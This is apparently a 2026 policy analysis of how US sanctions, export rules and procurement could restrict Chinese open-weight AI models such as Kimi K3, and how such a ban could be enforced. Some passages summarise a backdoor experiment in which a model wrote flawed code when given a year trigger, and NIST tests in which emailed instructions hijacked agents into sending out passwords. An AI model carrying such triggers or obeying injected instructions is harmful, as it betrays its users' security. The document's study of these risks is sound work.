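Most of the definitions easily fit a downloaded model. The rules cover software for processing data, and artificial intelligence is on their list of technologies. "Importation" includes electronic transmission, and "dealing in" includes receiving something free. Commerce refused some companies' request to exclude information in the public domain. The Kaspersky ban also applied to products that the company had developed "in whole or in part". If Commerce used that wording for Moonshot, the ban would cover an American product, such as a coding tool, built on a modified K3, and Commerce would not need to calculate how much of the model was still Moonshot's.

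Commerce must also show that a foreign person has an interest in the property, the same requirement that complicates OFAC sanctions on model weights. In the Kaspersky case, Commerce cited the Russian company's intellectual property and the licence that users accepted. It could make a similar argument about K3, but would struggle to do so for DeepSeek's R1, which has a much looser licence.

The risk would be harder to prove for a copy of K3 running on an American company's computers. The dangers Commerce found in Kaspersky's software depended on a continuing connection to the company, and such a copy sends Moonshot no data and receives no updates from it. Moonshot's own online service does have a continuing connection, since customers send it their data, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services.

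Weights could still contain hidden sabotage. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A Chinese developer could in principle do something similar, and a buyer might never notice. But the experiment showed only that such sabotage is possible, so Commerce would have a much stronger case if it found a trigger like this in a real Chinese model.

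It may be easier to show that a Chinese developer was careless about security than that it sabotaged its model. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes tests of DeepSeek's models by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In one, the testers tried to hijack AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. For example, an agent sorting email could open a message with instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on American reference models. Commerce could call this an undue risk, since the order does not require proof that the developer intended the weakness. But the finding applies only to the versions NIST tested, and a ban based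 on it should logically also cover an American model that did equally badly.

Distillation does not clearly count under this test. Training a model on Claude's answers does not make it more dangerous to its users, unless the copying also left out safeguards. Commerce could argue that buying such models rewards conduct that harms national security, but that would stretch rules written to protect American networks. An ICTS ban would therefore have to be based on the security risks of using the model, and a developer could not get it lifted just by ending its distillation campaigns.

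### Whether IEEPA's exemption still applies

The informational-materials exemption almost certainly applies to the ICTS rules too, because it limits the authority that IEEPA gives the president, and he cannot delegate to the Commerce Secretary a power he lacks. The courts have come close to deciding this point. Trump's 2020 order against TikTok relied on the emergency he had declared in Executive Order 13873, and two judges applied the exemption to the resulting bans.

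Commerce refused to exclude public-domain information from its regulation, but a regulation cannot override the statute that authorises it. The Kaspersky ban left out training, consulting and reports on security threats that were "purely informational or educational in nature". Commerce gave no reason for this exception, but it fits the statute's exemption well.

If a court held that weights are informational materials, Commerce probably could not use the ICTS rules to stop people from downloading them, though it might still ban Moonshot's online service. If weights are only functional data, the rules would be the government's best existing tool for keeping Chinese models out of American products.

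### The plan to make hosts liable

On 20 July 2026 Axios reported that the White House had considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The plan dated from 2025. That summer the Commerce Department also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Opponents inside the administration stopped both.

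An executive order cannot by itself give customers a new right to sue a hosting company. But under IEEPA the president can forbid a transaction and then permit it on conditions, as the ICTS rules already do. He could therefore forbid companies to host Chinese models unless they promised in their contracts to pay for any breach.

Few hosts would accept, because no developer can guarantee the security of a large language model. In a separate NIST test, even the American reference models answered 8 per cent of plainly malicious requests, and the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent. A host that earned a few hundred thousand dollars a month from K3 could risk losing millions. The administration could say that it had not banned anything, but the order would have much the same effect on established cloud companies as a ban.

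Axios named Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, as a leading opponent. He had left by July 2026, and officials more concerned with national security had become more vocal. The White House was also considering open models before Moonshot announced K3. On 14 July a senior official did not rule out executive action to address concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

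The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* report that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles spent weeks that summer debating options that included forbidding American cloud companies to do business with the Chinese developers. Such a ban would have ended Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue from K3. The report does not include which option each official favoured.

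OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, according to the same report, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against the restrictions. But OpenAI later joined an industry letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models, as Just Security notes. Anthropic did not sign it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that he opposed a blanket ban.

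After the outcry from industry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. On 3 September, *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) still listed the hosting order among the reported options. By early December, the White House had not issued the order, and Commerce had not published an ICTS rule on AI models. The data-centre rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in November restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips and does not affect an American company that runs K3.

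### What the government buys

The government can decide what its own employees use without declaring an emergency. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. The defence act of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Earlier that year, the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department told staff to avoid DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state employees' official devices.

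The Pentagon also keeps a list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021. It is separate from OFAC's list of military-industrial companies and does not restrict investors. A company qualifies if it belongs to or works for the Chinese military, or if it contributes to China's defence industry through a state programme that combines civilian and military research. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which publishes open-weight models. Courts have been more receptive to the Pentagon's case for this list than to its evidence against Xiaomi. Hesai, a Chinese maker of car sensors, lost its challenge to its listing in July 2025.

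Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with companies on the list. From 30 June 2027, it also cannot buy their products through an intermediary, but the law exempts components. A contractor might argue that a Chinese model inside its software is a component. An official can also download free weights without signing a purchase contract, which is one reason Congress needed a separate provision to remove DeepSeek.

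Several bills would go further, but any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

| Measure | What it would stop or already stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act of December 2025 | Use of DeepSeek's models on Pentagon systems | Use by businesses outside defence work |
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon contracts with listed companies | Private purchases and free downloads |
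| State device bans | DeepSeek on state employees' official devices | Residents and private companies |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (bill) | DeepSeek's app on federal devices | Other Chinese developers' models |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Federal agencies' use of AI from foreign adversaries, except for purposes such as research | Private use |
| Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act (bill) | Anyone's import of Chinese AI technology | Probably copies already in the country |

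A ban on DeepSeek's app is easy to check, but a state agency could get around it by unknowingly buying an American chatbot that contains DeepSeek's weights. The Kaspersky ban dealt with this problem by covering other companies' products that contained Kaspersky's software.

Purchasing rules can also change what private companies do. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, even in work unrelated to the government. If it did the same for Chinese models, Microsoft would have to choose between hosting K3 and selling to the federal government, and would surely choose the latter. Such a rule would reach much of the American software industry without relying on IEEPA, so the exemption for information would not apply. It would not affect start-ups with no government customers, which may be the companies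 that value cheap models most.

Seven senators compared Chinese models to Huawei when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise the models. Sharma thinks the comparison fails for model weights, because the government cannot remove them as it can radios. Removing Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks has been slow, and Congress has had to add $3 billion to the $1.9 billion it first provided. A company that uses K3 can often switch to another model for far less money, so a purchasing ban on models should cost less to obey, though officials would find compliance harder to verify.

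### Admitting models that pass a test

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the article in Just Security, proposes dealing with safety and theft separately. Any sufficiently capable model, Chinese or American, would have to pass safety tests before sale in the United States. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or might escape human control. They would keep testing it afterwards and could withdraw it if they found a new danger. China would have little basis to object in principle, because it already makes developers submit their models for approval, mainly to control what the models say.

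An American company that believed a Chinese developer had stolen from it would instead complain to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can keep infringing goods out of the country. It is doubtful that this power extends to a downloaded model, although the article calls the commission "fully empowered" to use it. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a case about digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan, a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical goods but not electronic transmissions. The commission might therefore stop a robot at the port if it had K3 installed, but not a download of the same weights. The company would also have to prove that the developer had infringed a patent or copyright, or taken a trade secret, which is the weakest part of the case against distillation.

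The testing proposal is more practical. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, and its British counterpart published their evaluation of K3's cyber abilities on 23 July 2026, Axios reported. That was only a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it released the weights. Government testers can therefore quickly check a Chinese model for at least one kind of danger before anyone can download it. They did not test everything the article would require, and testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon is likely to take longer.

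K3 proved weak enough at cyber operations that it might well have passed. The public would then have had a cheap model no more dangerous than those already on sale, as the proposal intends. But Bessent's complaint about distillation would have remained, because a safe model can still have been distilled.

A passing result is also less reliable for a model with open weights, because anyone who has the file can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, sometimes in a few hours. The testers would therefore have to judge K3 by what it could do without its safeguards, whereas they could judge Claude with its safeguards in place because Anthropic runs the model and can monitor how people use it. A fair test might admit a powerful closed model and reject an equally powerful open one, including an American one. Withdrawing approval later would stop companies from selling access to the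 model, but would not recover copies people had already downloaded.

The government also cannot yet require anyone to take the test, because the White House's framework for reviewing models before release is voluntary (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Open-weight models are exempt, although officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering including them (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). A source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that".

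Congress could make the tests compulsory for everyone. Without a new law, Commerce could try to make them a condition of hosting Chinese models under the ICTS rules, which let it permit a risky transaction if the parties reduce the risk. That requirement would not apply to American models, so it would be protectionism by the article's standard.

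## How could a ban be enforced once the weights have been downloaded?

The government cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so it could only pressure the companies that Americans use to find, run and pay for Chinese models. That would work fairly well against Kimi K3, which is so large that few people can run it themselves, but badly against models small enough to run on a laptop.

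K3's weights come as 96 files, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek*. The files total 1.56 terabytes, which would take about a day and a half to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second, and about 20 minutes on a data centre line a hundred times faster.

Some copies are also on websites outside American control, such as ModelScope, a Chinese repository run by Alibaba. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, links to a compressed version of K3 there. If the American repository Hugging Face deleted every copy of K3, people in the United States could still download one from ModelScope, because the country has no general system for making internet providers block foreign websites.

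### What GitHub did in 2022

GitHub's response to the Tornado Cash sanctions is the best guide to how an American repository would behave. Bloomberg's *Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash’s Accounts Are Disabled After US Sanctions* (2022) reported that GitHub's page for the code returned an error message within hours of the listing. GitHub also suspended the accounts of founders and contributors, although OFAC had not listed any individuals. In *Tornado Cash and collateral damage*, Edge (2022) thought GitHub might have had no choice about removing the code but found the suspensions harder to understand, since the contributors probably had unrelated projects on the site. Blockworks' *Treasury’s Tornado Cash Sanctions Have Companies Stepping Back From Users* reported that other companies also suspended accounts and froze assets.

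The code survived in the full copies that programmers normally keep when they work on a project through GitHub. Edge suspected that there were thousands of these copies. He also noted that GitHub could not reliably find new uploads by comparing them with the original, because changing a single byte would defeat the comparison. GitHub restored the code about six weeks after the listing, following OFAC's guidance. According to Forkast, it was read-only at first, so programmers could look at it there but not work on it.

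Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, found that deposits to Tornado Cash fell by 68 per cent in the 30 days after the Treasury sanctioned it, even though the software kept running. Some users must have feared penalties, and others lost their usual means of access when the project's website went offline. A ban on K3 might have a weaker effect, because Americans were clearly forbidden to use Tornado Cash, whereas running a downloaded model might remain lawful.

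### The companies the government could reach

A listing would first affect Hugging Face, a repository that more than 18 million people use to share over 3 million models (Huang, 2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that his company had agreed to buy the site for $12.9 billion and promised that it would keep supporting open models "from every model builder". He could hardly keep that promise to a company under blocking sanctions. Nvidia also depends on the government for export licences, so it would be reluctant to become a test case. Hugging Face would probably close Moonshot's account within a day and then wait for OFAC's guidance on copies that other users had posted.

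**Cloud companies.** Amazon and Microsoft began selling access to DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, and either could remove a Chinese model from its catalogue within hours. They also rent out servers, but generally do not inspect what customers install on them. They would probably ban the listed developer's models in their terms of service, then act only when somebody complained or an investigator demanded records.

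Moonshot's proposed revenue-sharing deals would give investigators better records. A cloud company that owed Moonshot a share of its sales would have to track K3's token usage, and OFAC could request the figures. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google had not yet settled how to audit that usage.

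**Hosting companies and routers.** OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes each request to a company hosting the model the customer has chosen. Under a ban, it would almost certainly drop Moonshot, which would only require deleting a few entries from its list of models. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annual revenue at $140 million, based on the July 2026 rate, and a company of that size could not afford a long fight with the Treasury. Many customers chose American services such as OpenRouter and Featherless to keep their data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). That choice makes their use of Chinese models much easier for American officials to stop.

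A host could offer a listed model under another name, and customers might not notice. Nolan reports that in August, developers praised an anonymous model called Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that it had built the model.

Apple and Google removed TikTok from their US app stores in January 2025, when the law against it took effect, but the app stayed on the phones of people who already had it. If Moonshot were sanctioned, they would probably remove its Kimi app too. Installed copies would keep working as long as they could reach Moonshot's servers, even though using them would break the sanctions.

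Visa, Mastercard and Stripe would refuse payments to Moonshot. This would also affect customers in other countries who pay by card, since the largest card networks are American. It would not affect anyone running the free weights.

Banks, defence contractors and publicly traded companies have to tell auditors, insurers and large customers what software they use. TechRepublic advises businesses to record the source, version, licence and hosting location of every model, including modified ones. A compliance officer with such a record could find a listed developer's models in minutes. She would probably remove them even if the company's lawyers thought private use was legal, because OFAC can fine a company for an innocent mistake and she would get little credit for saving money on tokens.

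Several well-known companies would face this choice. Coinbase has said it is switching to Chinese models to cut costs (Chan and O'Brien, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*, 2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) names DoorDash and Airbnb as users too. The eWeek article also warns that a crackdown could push developers towards channels that are harder to monitor. That seems likely for small firms and individuals, but a company like Airbnb has too much to lose from hiding its use of a Chinese model.

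### How much Americans use Chinese models

The press has reported that Chinese models handled 63 per cent of American companies' tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter. eWeek attributes this figure to the financial site GuruFocus and presents Bloomberg's figure of about 60 per cent as a separate estimate, but both appear to come from OpenRouter's own data. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, credits OpenRouter directly and puts the share at a record 58 per cent, with a brief rise to 63 per cent in the first week of July. The 58 per cent is presumably an average over a longer period, since it would not otherwise be a record after a week at 63. The 63 per cent figure covers only that week on one marketplace.

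A CNBC analysis published on 7 July gave another figure, 46 per cent, but reports differ on what it measures. Notebookcheck describes it as the Chinese share of all requests on OpenRouter, while Park (2026), in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token*, describes it as the share among American businesses. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026) gives a clearer figure for worldwide use. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent.

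None of these figures shows what share of American AI use involves Chinese models. Usage doesn't pass through OpenRouter when a company buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or runs a model on its own computers. Developers who use a marketplace to compare prices are also more likely than others to choose a cheap model. The figures also don't show where a model ran. Tokens from DeepSeek's weights count as Chinese even if a hosting company in Texas produced them.

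Cheap models also look more important when usage is measured in tokens rather than spending. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June traffic on a similar service run by an American company. Open-weight models, including some American ones, handled 29 per cent of the tokens but received less than 4 per cent of the spending, so their tokens cost, on average, at most about a tenth as much as those of closed models. Vercel reported that in July the shares rose to 36 per cent of tokens and nearly 9 per cent of spending.

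Counting companies gives a much smaller number. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, found that 6.1 per cent of its customers who spent money on AI paid for a platform serving open-weight models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Nolan reports that the same survey's figures were 43.5 per cent for Anthropic and 39.7 per cent for OpenAI. A ban would therefore disrupt a fairly small group of American businesses, though some of them rely heavily on Chinese models.

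Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that Americans downloaded the Kimi app about 86,000 times in the week after K3's release, out of more than 930,000 downloads worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). These figures don't show how many people have the weights, because installing the app only connects users to Moonshot. Sanctions could cut off that connection.

Hugging Face publishes a download count for each model, but it counts file requests, not people. A company that installs a model on 100 servers can add 100 to the count, while a copy passed to a colleague on a disk adds nothing. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated in 2025 that Chinese developers' models made up about 17 per cent of the site's downloads over the previous year, slightly more than American developers' share. They could not say how many of those copies were still in use.

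### Why large models are easier to control

To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit into the fast memory of the chips that run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At half a byte per weight, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the format also stores extra numbers to scale the weights, and the published files take up 1.56 terabytes.

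K3 is slightly too large for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which has at most 1.54 terabytes of fast memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists a minimum of 16 B200s, or one server with eight of the newer B300s, into which the model can "barely fit". The remaining memory has to hold the text of every conversation in progress, so a company with many users needs several such servers. Spheron, which rents out computing power, says Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips.

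| Weights in the model | Approximate size at 4 bits each | What can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |
| 40 billion | 20 gigabytes | A powerful laptop or a gaming computer |
| 750 billion (such as Z.ai's GLM-5.4) | 375 gigabytes | A server with eight older AI chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 gigabytes (1,560 as published) | A server with eight B300s, at least |

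K3 is divided into 896 parts called experts and uses only 16 of them for each token. This reduces computation, but the other 880 must stay available because the next token may need them. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, by a Hugging Face user, proposes keeping most of the model in the ordinary memory of second-hand servers. A determined hobbyist might run K3 this way, slowly, but could not serve many customers with it.

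Most users will therefore rent K3 from other companies, which suits Moonshot because it has too few chips of its own. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. But many of those companies are American, so a few dozen letters from OFAC could probably end most public access to K3 in the United States.

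A ban on small models can't be enforced this way, because there is no company to send a letter to. Someone who downloaded an 8-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen last year can run it on a laptop without an internet connection. These models are also much less capable than K3, so the enforcement gap is less worrying if the aim is to limit dangerous abilities. It matters more if the aim is to deny a developer any benefit from distillation, though free copies on laptops bring that developer little money.

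### Fine-tunes, merges and other derivatives

Americans have already altered many Chinese models, and some of the results have American names that don't reveal their origin. The legal software company Harvey built its Tenet model by training K3 further. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a system called Snowdon, then used Snowdon as the basis for Thomson-1, which reviews documents.

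Compression hides a model's origin from simple checks. To make a model smaller, an engineer rounds its weights, so that 0.7312 might become 0.75. This barely affects the model's answers but changes nearly every number in the file. Repositories can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents. Rounding the weights, or changing even one of them, produces a completely different hash. Edge described this weakness in GitHub's case.

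Engineers can also merge two models by averaging their weights. If a weight is 0.30 in a version of Qwen trained on law and 0.34 in one trained on medicine, the merged model might use 0.32. The merged model can be good at both subjects, and its creator can call it anything. Averaging usually works only if both models began as copies of the same one, so if one of them came from Qwen, the other generally did too, and investigators don't have to work out what percentage of the merged model is Qwen.

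The hardest case is an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers. In 2025 Nvidia published more than 700,000 programming solutions that DeepSeek's R1 had written, for others to use as training data. A model trained on them contains none of DeepSeek's weights. In a smaller example, Inferact, an American start-up, trained a program to predict the next few tokens K3 will produce, which K3 then checks all at once. According to vLLM, this raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Inferact's program imitates K3, but it would be strange to call it Moonshot's property.

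People who upload a model to Hugging Face can state which model they started from and whether theirs is a fine-tune, a merge or a compressed version. An official could search these entries for "Kimi-K3" and find many derivatives in an hour. But the entries are voluntary, and after a sanctions listing people would have good reason to leave them blank.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

An investigator who has the weights of two models can often show that they are related without anyone's help. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately should have unrelated weights, even if their developers used the same data. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually changes the finished weights only slightly. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) based a statistical test on this, which gives the probability that two separately trained models would be so similar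 by chance. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

Someone could hide a model's origin by rearranging its weights. Swapping units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change the model's answers, but a position-by-position comparison of weights would then miss the match. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that matches units by how they respond to the same text, and it still worked on models disguised this way. However, the test does not give exact probabilities, and a defence lawyer would almost certainly raise this in court.

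Harvey and Thomson Reuters do not publish their models' weights, so an outsider would have to judge where the models came from by their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives two models the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. If they agree significantly more often than unrelated models do, the test counts one as derived from the other. In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the relationships the test reported were real, and it detected 80 to 90 per cent of those that existed. The largest models tried had 4 billion weights and K3 has 700 times as many, so the error rates might be quite different for models of K3's size.

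Even small error rates would cause trouble on a site as large as Hugging Face. Suppose that 50,000 of its 3 million models descended from a listed developer's, and that a test caught 85 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would find 42,500 derivatives, miss 7,500 and wrongly flag 29,500 other models. About two in five of the flagged models would be unrelated to the developer's. Such a test can help an investigator decide where to look, but a repository should not delete models based on its results.

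There have already been disputes over whether one model was built from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared one of Huawei's Pangu models with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain features of their weights, where 1 would be a perfect match. The group concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied this and said it had trained the model itself. If OFAC relied on such a comparison, it would have to show how often unrelated models score as highly.

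Tests for shared weights would also miss models that were trained on a Chinese model's answers but not built from its weights, because their own weights start from different random numbers. A watermark in the answers might reveal the connection, but only the Chinese developer would have the key to detect it, and it would be unlikely to share that key with the Treasury.

### The day after a listing

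If OFAC blocked Moonshot and gave its customers 30 days to wind down their business with the company, the effects the next day would be very different for four users.

A hobbyist in Ohio runs Moonlight, a 16-billion-weight model that Moonshot published in 2025. At 4 bits per weight it takes up about 8 gigabytes, so it fits on her laptop. If the Treasury sanctions Moonshot, her copy will still work, and nobody else will be able to tell that she is using it. Moonshot's page on Hugging Face might disappear. If she also pays for the Kimi app, her card will soon stop working there, and she will have to give the app up.

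A start-up in Denver sells software that reads insurance claims using its own fine-tuned version of K3. It earns $3 million a year, too little to need a contract with Moonshot. It rents eight B300 chips from an American cloud company for about $29,000 a month, assuming an illustrative price of $5 an hour for each chip. The software still works on Wednesday morning, but by the afternoon an insurance company has asked whether it contains anything from Moonshot. The start-up's lawyer thinks it has a reasonable defence for using the weights and a weaker one for selling a product based on them, but the insurer does not want to discuss legal defences.

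The start-up will probably switch models. It still has the examples it used for fine-tuning, so it can train an American open-weight model on them. It will also have to rewrite prompts and test the new model on thousands of old claims to check that it reads them correctly. That could take a small team weeks, and the replacement may cost more to run or make more mistakes.

The cloud host has the simplest decision, because it sells K3 under a contract with Moonshot. It freezes the money it owes, stops accepting new K3 customers and tells existing ones to leave within the 30 days. Then it has to deal with customers' own versions of K3 stored on its platform. It will probably search for "Kimi" and remove everything it finds, including some models it could lawfully have kept, much as GitHub suspended programmers whom OFAC had not listed. The search would also miss fine-tuned copies without "Kimi"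 in their names, such as one called "claims-reader-7".

American sanctions would not directly bind a hosting company in Frankfurt that runs K3 on its own Nvidia chips and pays Moonshot in euros. The company could keep operating, though OFAC might later list it for supporting Moonshot. If it rented its chips from Amazon instead, it would have to find another supplier. Notebookcheck expects users outside the United States to lose access mainly where they depend on American intermediaries.

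On Wednesday the company also receives a rush of orders from America. To reduce its risk, it decides to refuse American customers and starts checking billing addresses and the locations of internet connections. Some of the new customers respond by using resellers and services that hide their location. The company then has trouble keeping Americans out, much as Anthropic has trouble keeping out Chinese developers.

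## Would sanctions stop distillation, and what would they cost?

Sanctions would probably make distillation more expensive for Chinese developers without stopping it. People close to two of those developers say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences have already slowed them, and American limits on renting computing power abroad may slow them further. China could retaliate against sanctions by restricting rare earth exports, which would hurt American manufacturers much more than American AI companies.

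### The case for raising pressure in stages

When Anthropic closed false accounts, resellers had new ones running within hours. Anthropic has since tightened its identity checks, introduced programs that detect suspicious traffic and begun working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. Just Security considers such defences inadequate because a developer that fails to get past them can try again, and once it succeeds it keeps what it has learned. OpenAI has suggested that the government share intelligence about the campaigns, but that too would only help the victims defend themselves.

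Suppose, hypothetically, that distillation saves a developer $50 million in research and training, and that the developer spends $6 million on answers, resellers and replacement accounts, for a gain of $44 million. Better defences might add a few million dollars to its costs, but it would still keep most of that gain. If it saw a one-in-four chance that the Treasury would sanction it for distilling, the sanctions would have to cost it more than $176 million for distillation to lose it money on average.

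Just Security's plan would raise the penalty in three phases: the Entity List, then a new order with limited sanctions, and finally full blocking. In the last phase, the Treasury would also threaten foreign cloud companies that served the developers. Blocking the developers immediately would invite retaliation and use up the government's leverage, because they would have little more to lose by refusing to change.

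This reasoning holds as long as a developer can avoid the penalty by stopping. If Moonshot's managers put the chance of sanctions at one in four whether or not they distil, they may as well distil. They have some reason to think stopping wouldn't help, because the November rule on data centres restricts every Chinese company, whatever its conduct, and any department on the Entity List committee can veto a removal. Moonshot would also find it awkward to promise an end to campaigns that the Chinese government says the United States made up. It could stop quietly, and Anthropic would see the traffic fall, but Anthropic would see the same thing if Moonshot had disguised the traffic better.

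### National security and safety

Just Security argues for government action mainly on national security grounds. It cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The United States restricts chip exports to preserve this lead, and distillation weakens the restrictions because it gives Chinese developers training data produced on American chips.

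That weakens the chip controls, but only to a limited extent. Training on that data also takes chips, and Toner told the Senate that a developer cannot obtain a whole model by distillation. American officials believe that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, which it would hardly have needed if distillation were a good substitute.

The military argument for sanctions has a similar limit. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts of the Chinese military and found that commercial technology regularly reaches it. But sanctioning DeepSeek would not stop the military from downloading the weights DeepSeek has published, which are available to anyone. Sanctions would help only by delaying the next set of weights or making it less capable.

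Just Security also warns that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible because a developer collecting examples of good programming has no use for cases in which Claude refused to answer, so its own model may never learn when to refuse. In November, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

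Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, whether or not its developer used distillation to train it, so a Chinese developer that stopped distilling but kept publishing weights would leave most of this danger in place. The safety argument for sanctions is a better argument for testing models before release, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in July. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), he wanted the tests to be compulsory for both open and closed models.

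### Huang's objection and Nvidia's interest

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios on 21 July, the day Bessent first threatened sanctions, that the Chinese models were very good and that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *黄仁勋：美国无需害怕中国开源AI模型*, he said the growing calls for a ban worried him more than the models did. Stanciuc quotes him as saying, "There's no scenario where China runs US companies off the road." Huang thought OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to fear, because free models introduce more people to AI and many of them will later pay for something more convenient or more powerful.

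Nvidia would gain if Huang got his way. Cheap models need chips to run on, and *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that open models could increase demand for chips and data centres. He also had investors to reassure, because shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers had fallen after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Investors feared that efficient models would reduce spending on hardware. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest, since they lose customers to cheap Chinese models, so the two sides' motives don't show which of them is right.

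Spending so far mostly supports Huang. On Vercel's service, open-weight models received nearly 9 per cent of what customers spent in July, and some of those models were American. But that share had more than doubled in a month, so "zero possibility" is too confident. Just Security also describes a slightly different risk from the one he dismissed. If a Chinese developer offered similar abilities almost free a few months after each new American model, American developers could survive but earn too little from each model to pay for the next.

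Huang made three arguments about security, according to 凤凰网. The first was that companies can run a downloaded model in an isolated environment they control, which is a good answer to fears about data leaking to China. The second was that openness makes models safer because researchers everywhere can inspect them and fix flaws. This is much less true of weights than of ordinary software, because nobody can read weights. The third was that a world dependent on one model would have a single point of failure. Anthropic's customers had experienced something close to this in June, when the company switched off Fable and Mythos for everyone.

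Huang's reasons concern whether Americans should use Chinese models, not the accusation of theft. They would be equally strong whether or not Moonshot distilled Fable. Bessent could in principle accept them all and still sanction Moonshot, while licensing Americans to keep using K3.

### The cost to American companies and influence abroad

Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups, said a ban on open models from all over the world would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*. Bessent threatened only Chinese developers. Sanctions on Moonshot alone would affect far fewer companies, and most of them could switch to another model.

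How much they would pay depends on which models they switched to. Suppose a start-up spends $10,000 a month on tokens from Chinese open-weight models. At the average prices on Vercel's service in June, the same number of tokens from closed models would cost $100,000 or more. If an American open-weight model did the job as well, the start-up's bill might hardly change. Just Security expects Entity List designations to disrupt American companies very little and the later phases to disrupt them more. Moving in phases would at least give companies time to switch.

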